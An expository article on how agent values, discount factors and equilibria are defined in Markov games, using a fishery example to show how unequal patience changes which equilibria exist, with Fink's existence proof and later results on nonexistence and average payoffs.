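# Discounted expected utility in Markov games whose agents have different utilities

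## How each agent's value is defined in a Markov game

A Markov game, more often called a stochastic game in game theory, is a mathematical model of several agents who act simultaneously at each step in an environment that their actions change. Economists use it to study firms that compete over many years, and computer scientists use it to study programs that learn alongside each other. The standard analysis defines each agent's value as the expected sum of its gains over the course of play, with later gains counting for less than earlier ones. An equilibrium is a combination of behaviours in which no agent could raise its own value by changing only its own behaviour. The agents may want different things, and they may differ in how much they care about the future. Both differences enter through the definition of value, so an error in that definition can lead an analyst to the equilibria of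 a different game.

### States, actions and policies

The state s of a Markov game describes the current situation completely enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. In each state, every agent i picks an action a_i without seeing the others' choices. Together, these actions form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The state and joint action determine the extrinsic reward r_i(s, a), which is the number agent i receives from the environment or the rules of the game at that step. They also determine the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, where the agents choose again.

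In a simple example of a Markov game, two agents fish from one stock, which is either healthy or collapsed. While the stock is healthy, each agent either restrains itself, for a reward of 2, or takes, for a reward of 3. If both restrain themselves, the stock is still healthy at the next step. If either takes, the stock collapses permanently, and both agents receive a reward of 0 at every later step, whatever they do.

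| Healthy stock | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restrains | rewards 2 and 2, stock stays healthy | rewards 2 and 3, stock collapses |
| Agent 1 takes | rewards 3 and 2, stock collapses | rewards 3 and 3, stock collapses |

Within a single step, neither agent's reward depends on the other's action. The agents affect each other only through the stock. The example is a toy, but *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists species interaction in fisheries among the model's applications, along with advertising and pricing.

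Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In *Stochastic games* (2015), Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version had two players with exactly opposed interests. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, describes it as a collection of payoff matrices. Player I picks a row, player II picks a column, and player II pays player I the number in that cell. The cell also determines the probability that they face each matrix next.

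Shapley assumed that the game has some chance of stopping at every step instead of discounting future payments, and Raghavan points out that the analysis is equivalent. If play survives each step with probability 0.9, a payment ten steps away has about a 35 per cent chance of arriving, so its expected worth is the same as under a discount factor of 0.9. But the game stops for every agent at once, so on this interpretation they all share one discount factor. If agent 1 has a factor of 0.9 and agent 2 a factor of 0.2, the factors have to describe something private to each agent, most naturally its patience.

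A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action probabilities. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) starts from the most general kind, in which these probabilities may depend on the whole history of states and actions. In a Markov policy, they depend only on the current state and possibly the step number. In a stationary policy, they depend only on the current state. For example, "restrain whenever the stock is healthy" is stationary, while "restrain for ten steps, then take" is Markov but not stationary. A policy profile π consists of one policy for each agent, and π_−i denotes the policies of everyone except agent i.

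In the fishery, memory adds very little. If the stock started healthy and is healthy now, both agents must have shown restraint at every step, so there is no past offence to punish. In larger games, agents can seldom infer so much about past actions from the current state.

### The discounted sum

Given a profile π and a starting state s, the value of agent i is

V_i^π(s) = E[ Σ γ_i^t U_i(s_t, a_t) ], where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and s_0 = s.

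Here U_i is the agent's utility at a step, which for now can be the reward r_i. The discount factor γ_i satisfies 0 ≤ γ_i < 1, and each step of delay multiplies utility by γ_i. With γ_i = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. With γ_i = 0.2, they are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, which add up to 1.25, so the agent cares about hardly anything beyond the next step or two. E is the expectation, or average, over the randomness in the transitions and in the agents' choices of action.

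Writing the discount factor as γ_i makes patience a property of each agent rather than of the game, which departs from common practice. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) includes a single γ in the definition of the game, along with its states and transitions, and Ozdaglar and colleagues do the same.

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find these values. Because the weights shrink by the same factor at every step, everything after the first step is a copy of the original problem, started from the next state and multiplied by γ_i. For a stationary profile this gives a recursive form,

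V_i^π(s) = E[ U_i(s, a) + γ_i V_i^π(s′) ],

in which the policies in π generate the joint action a, and the transition probabilities generate the next state s′. There is one such equation for each state, all of them linear, with as many unknowns as equations. In the fishery, a collapsed stock has V_i = 0 + γ_i V_i, so its value is 0. If both agents always restrain, a healthy stock has V_i = 2 + γ_i V_i, so its value is 2/(1 − γ_i).

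The superscript π denotes the whole policy profile, not just agent i's own policy, because other agents' actions may enter agent i's utility directly and can also affect which state comes next. The fishery has only the second effect, but this is enough to make one agent's value depend on the other's policy. Suppose that agent 1, with γ_1 = 0.9, always restrains, and agent 2 restrains with probability q each time the stock is healthy. The recursion becomes V_1 = 2 + 0.9 q V_1, which gives V_1 = 2/(1 − 0.9q). With agent 1's policy, discount factor and rewards unchanged, V_1 is 20 for q = 1, about 3.64 for q = 0.5, and 2 for q = 0.

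*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a zero-sum game in which play alternates between two payoff matrices, the discount factor is 0.9, and both agents follow fixed stationary policies. Solving the two linear equations gives the row agent a value of 6.711 from the first matrix. The most it could guarantee itself there is 4.737, and it gets more because the column agent plays poorly. If the column agent switched to its best policy against the same row policy, the row agent's value would fall to about −1.26. The value of 6.711 therefore depends on both agents' policies and should not be read as a measure of how good the row agent's policy is.

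Values from different works may not be directly comparable, because Daskalakis and colleagues multiply the whole discounted sum by 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average of the rewards. Multiplying one agent's value by a positive constant never changes which of its policies is best, so the equilibria stay the same. The rescaling does change comparisons between agents. Mutual restraint is worth 20 to an agent with γ_i = 0.9 and 2.5 to an agent with γ_i = 0.2, but after the rescaling it is worth 2 to each.

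### Utility and reward

Ozdaglar and colleagues put the reward r_i directly into the sum. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, separate reward from utility. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, in games where the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Each agent maximises a discounted expected sum of its utility function U_i. They then note that in standard reinforcement learning this function maps directly to the extrinsic reward from the environment, so they treat U_i = r_i as a customary choice and not as part of the definition. They choose utility functions that give agents a social value orientation, which is a preferred division of reward between themselves and others. All agents have the same γ, so they do not differ in patience.

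A similar separation appeared earlier in social psychology. Interdependence theory, as McKee and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes a game's "given matrix", the payoffs set by the rules, from its "effective matrix", the same outcomes as a particular player evaluates them. In their example, an altruistic player and a competitive player start from the same given matrix. The altruistic player counts the other player's payoff as its own, while the competitive player tries to maximise the gap between their payoffs. As a result, they have different dominant actions, meaning actions that are best whatever the other player does.

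The same states, actions and transitions therefore define two games. The game in rewards uses r_i to evaluate them, and the game in utilities uses U_i. Because each agent maximises U_i, the equilibria of the game in utilities are the ones that matter for predicting behaviour. An observer who has only a record of payments sees the game in rewards.

### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose that every agent except i follows a fixed stationary policy. Averaged over the others' action probabilities, agent i's rewards and transitions then depend only on the state and its own action. Agent i therefore faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent choosing over time. Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal policies of this process are exactly agent i's best responses, the policies that maximise its value while the others keep theirs.

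When the other agents play stationary policies, agent i has a best response that is stationary and deterministic, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that no history-dependent policy can beat it. An analyst who wants to know whether agent i could gain by deviating therefore needs to check only stationary deterministic policies. This follows from the agent's objective being a discounted sum, and with some other objective a history-dependent policy could do better.

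A profile π is a Nash equilibrium from state s if every agent's policy is a best response to the others:

V_i^π(s) ≥ V_i^(π_i′, π_−i)(s) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of policies that depend only on the current state and satisfy this inequality from every state, including states that play would never reach. If the fishery's stock has already collapsed at the start, all rewards are 0 and no deviation gains anything, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium from that state, even one with foolish policies for a healthy stock. Markov perfection excludes those foolish profiles because the inequality must also hold when the stock is healthy. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite game with discounting has at least one Markov perfect equilibrium.

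In both definitions, each agent randomises independently according to its own policy, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues call such a joint policy a product policy. A general joint policy assigns probabilities to whole joint actions, so it can correlate the agents' choices. To carry it out, the agents need a common signal, such as a traffic light for two drivers at a crossing.

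A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the agents' play from which no agent gains by committing to a policy of its own before hearing the signal that coordinates them. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player who deviates has to act independently against the other player's overall action frequencies, and so loses any benefit of the correlation. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are some odd arrangements. Garrido-Merchán's example is rock-paper-scissors with a signal that makes both players show the same gesture, each gesture a third of the time. Both earn 0, and no fixed gesture chosen beforehand would earn more. But a player who had heard "rock" would know that the other was about to show rock and would want to switch to paper. Correlated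 equilibrium, a stricter concept, also requires that no player gain by switching after hearing the signal.

The value of correlation depends on when the agents get their signal. For example, the two fishing agents, each with a discount factor of 0.9, could restrain themselves half the time in three different ways.

| How the agents randomise | Value to each agent | Best deviation | Equilibrium? |
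|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin at every step | 3.23 | 3.64 | No |
| They share one coin, tossed anew at every step | 4.55 | 3.64 | Coarse correlated |
| They share one coin, tossed once at the outset | 11.5 | 11 | Coarse correlated |

With separate coins, the chance that both agents restrain is a quarter, and an agent does better by always restraining. A shared coin doubles that chance. If the agents toss it only once, half the time they restrain forever, for a value of 20, and half the time they both take immediately, for a value of 3, which averages 11.5. An agent who ignored the toss and always restrained would get 20 or 2, which averages 11. Farina and colleagues do not count the single-toss arrangement as a Markov equilibrium, because the agents' actions on later visits to the healthy state depend on an old toss as well as on the state.

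Their distinction also matters for computation. In a one-shot game, linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, which is much of the concept's appeal. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding the stationary Markov version is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Farina and colleagues found the same when only one player controls the transitions, although in that case the version with a single initial signal is still easy to reach by learning. The fishery is small enough to solve by hand, so these results don't affect it.

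### The pure equilibria of the fishery

If agent 2 takes, the stock collapses whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gets 3 by taking and 2 by not taking, so it takes too. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. Discount factors do not affect this comparison, so mutual taking is an equilibrium for every pair of them. It gives each agent its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds optimally. An agent can always secure 3 by taking at once, and the other agent can prevent it from getting more by taking too.

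Mutual restraint depends on patience. Against a partner who always restrains, an agent has only two policies worth comparing, since some stationary policy without randomising is a best response. Restraint is worth 2/(1 − γ_i) and taking is worth 3. Restraint is at least as good when 1 − γ_i is no more than 2/3, that is, when γ_i ≥ 1/3. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if this holds for both agents. The lopsided profiles, with one agent restraining and the other taking, are never equilibria, because the one who restrains would switch. (When both discount factors exceed 1/3 there is a further equilibrium, in which both agents randomise.)

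Suppose the discount factors are now γ = (0.9, 0.2). Mutual restraint is then worth 20 to agent 1 and 2.5 to agent 2. Agent 1 would be willing to restrain forever, but agent 2 takes because it prefers getting 3 now.

Agent 1 cannot change this. If agent 2 holds back for a step, it can get at most 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, by taking at the second step after agent 1 has left the stock alone. This is less than the 3 it gets by taking at the first step. Agent 2 therefore takes at the first step in every Nash equilibrium, with or without memory. It also does so in every coarse correlated equilibrium, since it could always commit to taking and ignore the signal. Agent 1's best response is to take, and both end up with 3. Agent 1, the patient agent, gets 17 less than under mutual restraint, entirely because of agent 2's discount factor.

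An analyst who gave both agents the factor 0.9 would find two pure equilibria here and might well predict the one worth 20. Averaging the two factors does not help, because the average is 0.55, well above 1/3, and mutual restraint still looks stable. Its stability depends on the less patient agent's factor, which the average hides.

### What the definition takes for granted

The easiest change to the formula is to let agents discount the future differently, which only requires adding an agent subscript to the discount factor. The calculation also rests on five less visible assumptions.

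Utility depends only on the current state and joint action. It therefore can't represent an agent who minds catching less than last year, or who bears a grudge, unless the state records last year's catch or the old offence. Adding this history to the state is often possible, but it creates a different game with more states and possibly more equilibria.

The utilities of separate steps add up, and the agent cares about the expected total. A sum of catches poorly describes what a boat owner wants if they need one good catch to pay off a debt and have little use for anything beyond it. It also poorly describes what someone wants if they would accept a lower average total to reduce the risk of a very bad total.

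Discounting is exponential, so each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under this assumption, an agent who now prefers a large reward at step 12 to a smaller one at step 10 will still prefer it when step 10 arrives. People sometimes deviate from this, for example when they plan to start saving next month and then postpone it month after month.

The definition also equates utility with reward. The 2 and the 3 in the fishery are payments. If agent 2 cared even a little about agent 1's catch, its utilities from restraint and taking would no longer be 2 and 3, and the threshold of 1/3 would be wrong.

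The last assumption is about what the agents know. In Shapley's model as Raghavan presents it, both players know every matrix and every transition probability, and because the game is zero-sum, each also knows the other's objective. Ozdaglar and colleagues study learners who know much less, including a setting in which a player does not observe the opponent's actions and may be unaware that there is an opponent. To find its best response, all an agent strictly needs to know about the others is their policies, but it needs their utilities and discount factors to work out what those policies will be. If agent 1 wrongly believes that γ_2 is 0.9, it may expect agent 2 to show restraint and therefore show restraint itself. It then gets 2, one less than it would have got by taking, and the stock is gone before it can use what it learned.

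## Fink's proof that a stationary equilibrium exists

In the fishery, mutual taking is an equilibrium for every pair of discount factors. It is much less obvious that an arbitrary Markov game has an equilibrium, because each agent's best response depends on the others' policies, and the agents may value different things and discount the future at different rates. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that every Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a profile of stationary policies in which each policy is a best response to the others.

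Fink had in mind firms competing for a market, where each period's competition depends on what the firms did in the previous one. The players in his paper minimise costs, so a negative cost is a gain. Each player has its own cost function and discount factor, which correspond to U_i and γ_i when costs are translated into utilities, so the theorem covers agents who differ in both. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, proves the same result with the usual single discount factor. Using a single discount factor is a modelling choice, because a stationary equilibrium exists without that assumption.

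### The steps of the proof

For any stationary profile π, each agent's values solve the linear equations of the recursive form, one for each state. Agent i's equations have the coefficient matrix I − γ_i P, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the transition probabilities that π generates. In every row, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries by 1 − γ_i. By a theorem of Hadamard's, the matrix therefore has no zero eigenvalue, so the equations have exactly one solution. Once π is fixed, each agent's system can be solved separately, with that agent's own discount factor.

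Next, let agent i choose freely while the others keep to π. Suppose it starts from a guess v_i(s) of what each state is worth. It can improve the guess by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)_i(s) = max over a_i of E[ U_i(s, a) + γ_i v_i(s′) ].

If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, the improved guesses differ by at most γ_i D, because the formula multiplies each guess by γ_i and the action that was best under one guess is still available under the other. Fink applies the operator T_π to all agents at once, so it shrinks the largest disagreement to at most max γ_i times its former size. An operator that always shrinks distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction, and the factor is its modulus. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, which repeated application approaches from any starting guess. The fixed point of T_π is the list of optimal values against π.

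In the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.5), the two agents' guesses converge at different speeds. If agent i's partner always restrains, agent i's improved guess for the value of a healthy stock is the larger of 2 + γ_i v_i and 3, where v_i is the current guess.

| Applications of T_π | Guess for agent 1 (γ_1 = 0.9) | Guess for agent 2 (γ_2 = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
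| 3 | 6.23 | 3.75 |
| Limit | 20 | 4 |

After the first application, each further one multiplies agent 1's error by 0.9 and agent 2's by 0.5. The proof works even if these factors differ, as long as the largest is below 1.

Agent i's best responses are the policies that attain the optimal values. When the agent assigns future states their optimal values, its expected payoff in each state is linear in its own action probabilities. A best response can therefore mix the actions tied for best in any proportions, but it must give all other actions probability zero. This makes the set of best responses convex (a mixture of two best responses is a best response) and closed (the limit of a sequence of best responses is a best response).

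An agent's value is not linear in its own stationary policy, which complicates the proof. For example, if agent i restrains with probability p and its partner with probability q, agent i's value from a healthy stock is (3 − p)/(1 − γ_i p q). Fink avoids this problem by evaluating an agent's choice one step at a time, holding the values of later states fixed.

The last step applies a fixed-point theorem that Kakutani published in 1941. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex region a nonempty, closed and convex subset of that region, and the rule has a closed graph. Then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. Here the rule assigns to each profile its set of best responses. Its graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of profiles converges and best responses to those profiles also converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the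 profiles. A profile that belongs to its own set of best responses is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Most of Fink's lemmas are used to prove that the graph is closed. They show that the optimal values change continuously with π and stay within a common bound, the largest one-step payoff divided by 1 − max γ_i. In the fishery with a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 30.

Fink adds that the argument also works if the agents may use only policies from some smaller closed and convex set. For example, a rule might require both fishing agents to restrain with a probability of at least 0.5. An agent strictly prefers more restraint whenever γ_i q exceeds 1/3. With γ = (0.9, 0.5), γ_1 q is at least 0.45, so agent 1 always restrains. This makes γ_2 q equal to 0.5, so agent 2 always restrains too. The constrained game therefore still has an equilibrium, as Fink's remark implies, and in this case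 it has only one.

Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964), printed directly after Fink's article in the same journal, extended the result to infinite action sets. The action sets must be compact, and the payoffs and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the actions. The proof uses a more general fixed-point theorem by Fan and Glicksberg in place of Kakutani's. Like Shapley, Takahashi uses a chance of stopping instead of discount factors. This chance may depend on the state and the actions, as long as it never falls below some positive number. But it is the same for all players, so only Fink's version applies to a patient agent facing an impatient one.

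### Why Shapley's shorter argument is not enough

In Shapley's zero-sum games, existence follows from a contraction argument alone. In Sorin's presentation, one assigns a provisional number to each state, adds the discounted number to the current payoffs, and solves the resulting one-shot matrix game in every state. A zero-sum matrix game has a single value, which changes by no more than the largest change in the payoffs. Because the provisional numbers are discounted by γ, the procedure is a contraction with modulus γ. The values of the stochastic game are its unique fixed point, and repeating the procedure computes them.

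With general utilities, a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different values. Suppose that both fishing agents have a discount factor of 0.9 and provisionally value a healthy stock at 20. In the resulting one-shot game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 to each agent, and mutual taking is an equilibrium worth 3 to each. The procedure therefore doesn't determine a single value to use in the next round. Fink uses a contraction only for one agent's optimisation against fixed opponents. To make the agents' policies consistent with one another, he needs Kakutani's theorem, which doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium or provide a way to compute one.

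Shapley's argument does not apply when the agents discount the future at different rates, even if their rewards sum to zero at every step. Suppose agent 1 gives agent 2 one unit of reward now and gets 1.5 units back at the next step. With γ = (0.9, 0.5), agent 1 values the exchange at −1 + 1.35 = 0.35 and agent 2 values it at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Both gain, so the game in discounted values is not zero-sum. Fink's theorem still applies.

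### The fishery's mixed equilibrium

When both discount factors exceed 1/3, the fishery has a third stationary equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. An agent randomises only if restraining and taking are worth the same to it. Taking is worth 3, so the healthy stock is worth 3 to it whatever it does. Restraint pays 2 now, and with probability q, the partner's probability of restraint, it preserves a stock worth 3 at the next step. The two actions are equally good when

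2 + 3γ_i q = 3, that is, when q = 1/(3γ_i).

Agent i's discount factor thus determines how often the other agent restrains. With γ = (0.9, 0.5), agent 2 restrains with probability 1/2.7 = 0.370, which keeps agent 1 indifferent. Agent 1 restrains with probability 1/1.5 = 0.667, which keeps agent 2 indifferent.

| Discount factors | Agent 1 restrains | Agent 2 restrains | Stock survives a step |
|---|---|---|---|
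| True: 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.370 | 0.247 |
| Assumed: 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.137 |

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for both agents is wrong only about agent 2's discount factor, yet the resulting prediction is wrong only about agent 1's behaviour. The predicted profile is also not close to an equilibrium. If agent 1 restrained with probability 0.370, restraint would be worth at most 2 + 0.5 × 0.370 × 3 = 2.56 to agent 2, so agent 2 would take instead.

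Because of the same reversal, inferring an agent's patience from its own behaviour is misleading. Agent 1's patience is not the reason it restrains more often than agent 2, even though it is the more patient of the two. If γ_1 rose from 0.9 to 0.99, agent 1 would still restrain with probability 0.667, and agent 2's probability of restraining would fall to 0.337.

The mixed profile satisfies every condition in Fink's theorem, but there are two reasons to doubt that real agents would play it. Each agent gets 3, no more than under mutual taking. Small errors also push play away from the mixture, because if agent 2 restrained with probability slightly above 0.370, agent 1 would no longer be indifferent and would always restrain. Both reasons concern learning and adjustment, which are not part of the definition of equilibrium.

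### Uncountably many states

Kakutani's theorem requires a compact set of policies, and the closed graph requires values that change continuously with the policies. With finitely many states, a stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities, and both conditions hold. The proof also extends to countably many states without much difficulty. Fink covers this case in a closing remark, if the costs are bounded, and Sorin approximates it by replacing all states beyond the n-th with a single state that pays 0 forever, then letting n grow. With a continuum of states, such as every possible size of a fish stock, a definition of closeness between policies that is loose enough to make the set of policies compact is generally too loose to keep the values continuous.

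For decades it was unclear whether this was only a weakness of the proof. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the theorem itself fails. In Levy's game, a state contains an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs, and each step deletes the first sign unless the agent's action ends the game. Only one agent has a real choice in each state. If the next agent is very likely to choose a particular action, the current agent wants to choose the same action when the first sign is a plus and the opposite action when it is a minus. Two states that differ only in their first sign lead to the same next state. Levy sets the payoffs so that, whatever probabilities the next agent gives its actions, the current agent strictly prefers one action in at least one of the two states. These conditions apply at every step along the sequence, and no measurable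 stationary policies satisfy them all. Without measurability, expected payoffs are undefined.

The game's transitions are deterministic and its agents share one discount factor, so neither randomness nor unequal patience explains why it has no stationary equilibrium. It still has none after small changes to the payoffs, the transitions or the discount factor. It lacks even stationary ε-equilibria, profiles in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

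Economists had often avoided such cases by assuming that transitions are noisy enough that no single next state has special importance. Formally, they assumed that the transition probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to one fixed distribution. Levy's article offered a second game to show that a stationary equilibrium can fail to exist even under this assumption, but McLennan found a serious error in its construction. In *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, Levy and McLennan (2015) replaced the example with one that has eight players and states between 0 and 1.

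In the new game, play either jumps to state 1, where everyone gets 0 forever, or moves to a random point to the right of the current state. In any stationary equilibrium, the actions of two players would push the expected future payoffs of two others further from zero as the state approaches 1. But those payoffs change continuously and must be zero at state 1, which is a contradiction for every discount factor. The first two players cannot avoid it by being indifferent between actions, because a payoff parameter varies with the state as erratically as a Brownian path.

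Nonexistence is a limited problem for applied work. Levy cites earlier results that games with this kind of noise always have stationary ε-equilibria, and that equilibria in policies with memory exist more generally. An analyst who divides a continuous stock into finitely many levels can also apply Fink's theorem, although the finite model's equilibria need not approximate a stationary equilibrium of the continuous model, which may not have one.

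### Average payoffs

The proof depends on discounting as much as on finiteness. If γ_i = 1, the modulus of the contraction is also 1, and each row of I − P sums to zero, so the linear equations no longer have a unique solution. One can still define a value as the long-run average payoff per step, but this average can jump when strategies change slightly. Suppose that agent 1 always restrains and agent 2 restrains with probability q. Agent 1's long-run average is 2 if q = 1. For any smaller q, even 0.999, the stock eventually collapses and the average is 0. With discounting, agent 1's value falls gradually as q decreases from 1. At γ_1 = 0.99, lowering q from 1 to 0.99 reduces that value, rescaled to an average, from 2 to about 1.

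The fishery still has equilibria under average payoffs, including mutual restraint, but it is not known whether every finite game does. Researchers usually look for a uniform equilibrium payoff, a list of payoffs that some strategy profile approximately delivers while remaining an approximate equilibrium over every sufficiently long horizon. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has one. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) still lists existence as open for three or more players.

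Much of the progress concerns absorbing games, such as the fishery, in which play can leave only one state. Solan settled the three-player absorbing case in 1999. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, added a class of games with any number of players, who earn nothing until the game ends and something positive afterwards. Their theorem requires that, in each connected group of joint actions that keep the game going, there is some way of ending the game that takes two or more players acting together.

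Computing discounted equilibria and letting γ approach 1 does not always lead to the average-payoff equilibria. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, recall an example by Sorin in which none of the payoffs that the discounted equilibria approach is a uniform equilibrium payoff.

When utilities are not discounted sums, an equilibrium may also require memory. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) describes a game with finitely many states in which two players take turns, and each wants play to stay forever in its own set of states. Such games always have Nash equilibria, but this one has no stationary equilibrium. Some of its stationary profiles do come arbitrarily close to being equilibria.

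### An equilibrium for the wrong discount factor

Fink's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for each list of discount factors, but a profile that is an equilibrium for one list may work badly for another. Solan (2018) illustrates this in *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* with a game in which agent 1 chooses whether to continue or stop and agent 2 chooses left or right.

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
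|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 continues | 1 and 0, same choice again | 0 and 1, same choice again |
| Agent 1 stops | 0 and 1 for ever | 2 and 0 for ever |

In the only equilibrium, agent 2 plays left with probability 2/3 and agent 1 stops with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). With payoffs rescaled to averages, agent 1 gets 2/3 and agent 2 gets 1/2 at every discount factor. Agent 2's minmax payoff is also 1/2, which it can secure by tossing a fair coin at every step. As γ approaches 1, the probability that agent 1 stops approaches 0. In the limiting profile, agent 1 never stops and agent 2 gets only 1/3, which is less than its minmax payoff.

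The same loss appears when an analyst misjudges one agent's patience. For a common factor of 0.9, agent 1 stops with probability 1/11. If agent 2's factor is really 0.5, this profile pays it 0.389. Agent 2 averages 1/3 per step before the game stops and 2/3 afterwards, and an impatient agent gives more weight to the early steps. The equilibrium for γ = (0.9, 0.5) has agent 1 stopping with probability 1/3, and it restores agent 2's payoff to 1/2. As in the fishery, agent 2's discount factor shows up in agent 1's policy. (Solan states that a profile computed for one factor and then held fixed also pays agent 2 1/3 as patience grows. On these payoffs the limit is 2/3, because agent 1 eventually stops, so the harm in holding a profile fixed comes from less patience and not from more.)

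Solan instead drops the equilibrium condition. A strategy profile is acceptable if it guarantees each player a stated payoff at every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Solan proves that every finite game has an acceptable profile that gives all players at least their long-run minmax payoffs, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall. Each player can carry out its part with a machine whose number of memory states is at most the number of game states times the number of players. The players must forgo any profitable deviations, so the profile is a plausible agreement but a poor prediction of what self-interested agents do.

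Neyman requires only an approximate equilibrium. Each player may weight the future differently, and geometric discounting is one case. If a game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for any tolerance ε there is a margin of error such that one profile is an ε-equilibrium for all lists of time preferences within that margin of each other. All finite two-player games have such a payoff, so small mistakes about patience need not be serious in them. In the fishery, mutual restraint is an exact equilibrium only if γ_2 ≥ 1/3, but at γ_2 = 0.33 agent 2 would gain only 0.015 by taking. The robust profile may need memory, even though exact equilibria for known discount factors do not. The margin is also small, so the result doesn't help someone who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5.

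Exact equilibria can be much more sensitive. The fishery's mixed equilibrium changes with every change in either factor, but its pure equilibria stay the same over wide ranges. *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) constructs a two-state continuous-time game in which the equilibrium is different at every discount rate, so no stationary profile is an equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players.

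### Several equilibria and no way to choose

Kakutani's theorem implies that at least one equilibrium exists, but it does not limit their number, and Fink's proof does not distinguish between the fixed points. For example, the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.5) has three stationary equilibria. Mutual restraint is worth 20 to the first agent and 4 to the second. Mutual taking is worth 3 to each agent, and so is the mixed equilibrium.

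An analyst might select mutual restraint because both agents prefer it, or might consider how confident each agent would have to be that the other will restrain. Agent 1 should restrain if it thinks agent 2 will do so with a probability above 0.370, but agent 2 needs a probability above 0.667 that agent 1 will restrain. A cautious agent 2 may therefore take, even though it would prefer the equilibrium in which both restrain. Both criteria are reasonable, but each is an addition to the Nash condition that the analyst has to defend separately. Neither determines which equilibrium a training process converges to, because that depends on how the agents learn.

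There may also be no algorithm for picking an equilibrium by its payoffs. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player's payoff falls within a given interval. No algorithm can decide this for stochastic games in general, even if rewards arrive only when play ends. For games without chance whose payoffs are discounted sums, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether some infinite sequence, each term of which is one of two given numbers, has a discounted sum exactly equal to a target. Nobody knows whether an algorithm for that exists. Restricting the search to stationary equilibria helps, because they can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.

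A small game by Renault and Ziliotto shows how hard it can be to hit a target exactly. Agent 1 can leave at the start, which gives it 1/2 per step and agent 2 nothing. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 can leave, which gives it 1/2 per step and agent 1 nothing. If both stay, they can collect rewards of 1 and 0 for N steps and then switch permanently to 0 and 1, but if they fail to coordinate, both lose 1 per step for ever. Neither agent stays for an average below 1/2. With a common discount factor, the two averages never add up to more than 1, so if both stay, each must get exactly 1/2, which requires γ^N = 1/2. For γ = 0.9057, N = 7 works, and payoffs of 1/2 for both are an equilibrium. For γ = 0.9, no whole number N works, and the only equilibrium payoffs are 1/2 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2.

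This sensitivity comes from giving both agents the same discount factor. Agent 1 collects first, so it gets an average of 1 − γ_1^N, and agent 2 gets γ_2^N. With γ = (0.5, 0.9), every N from 1 to 6 gives both agents at least 1/2, so cooperation no longer depends on the exact discount factors. If the two factors are swapped, no N gives both at least 1/2.

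## Two games between a patient and an impatient player

The value today of a later payment depends on a player's discount factor, so a patient and an impatient player can both gain if the impatient one collects early and the patient one collects late. Equally patient players can't gain from this trade, so an analyst who gives both players the same discount factor will miss it. The players may not be able to carry out the trade, because the one who collects first may have no reason to let the other collect later.

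### Dividing one unit in every round

In every round, a patient player (γ_1 = 0.9) and an impatient player (γ_2 = 0.5) have one unit to divide. Nothing carries over to the next round, so this is a Markov game with a single state, or repeated game. Payoffs are again rescaled by 1 − γ_i, so a player who always takes the whole unit has a payoff of 1.

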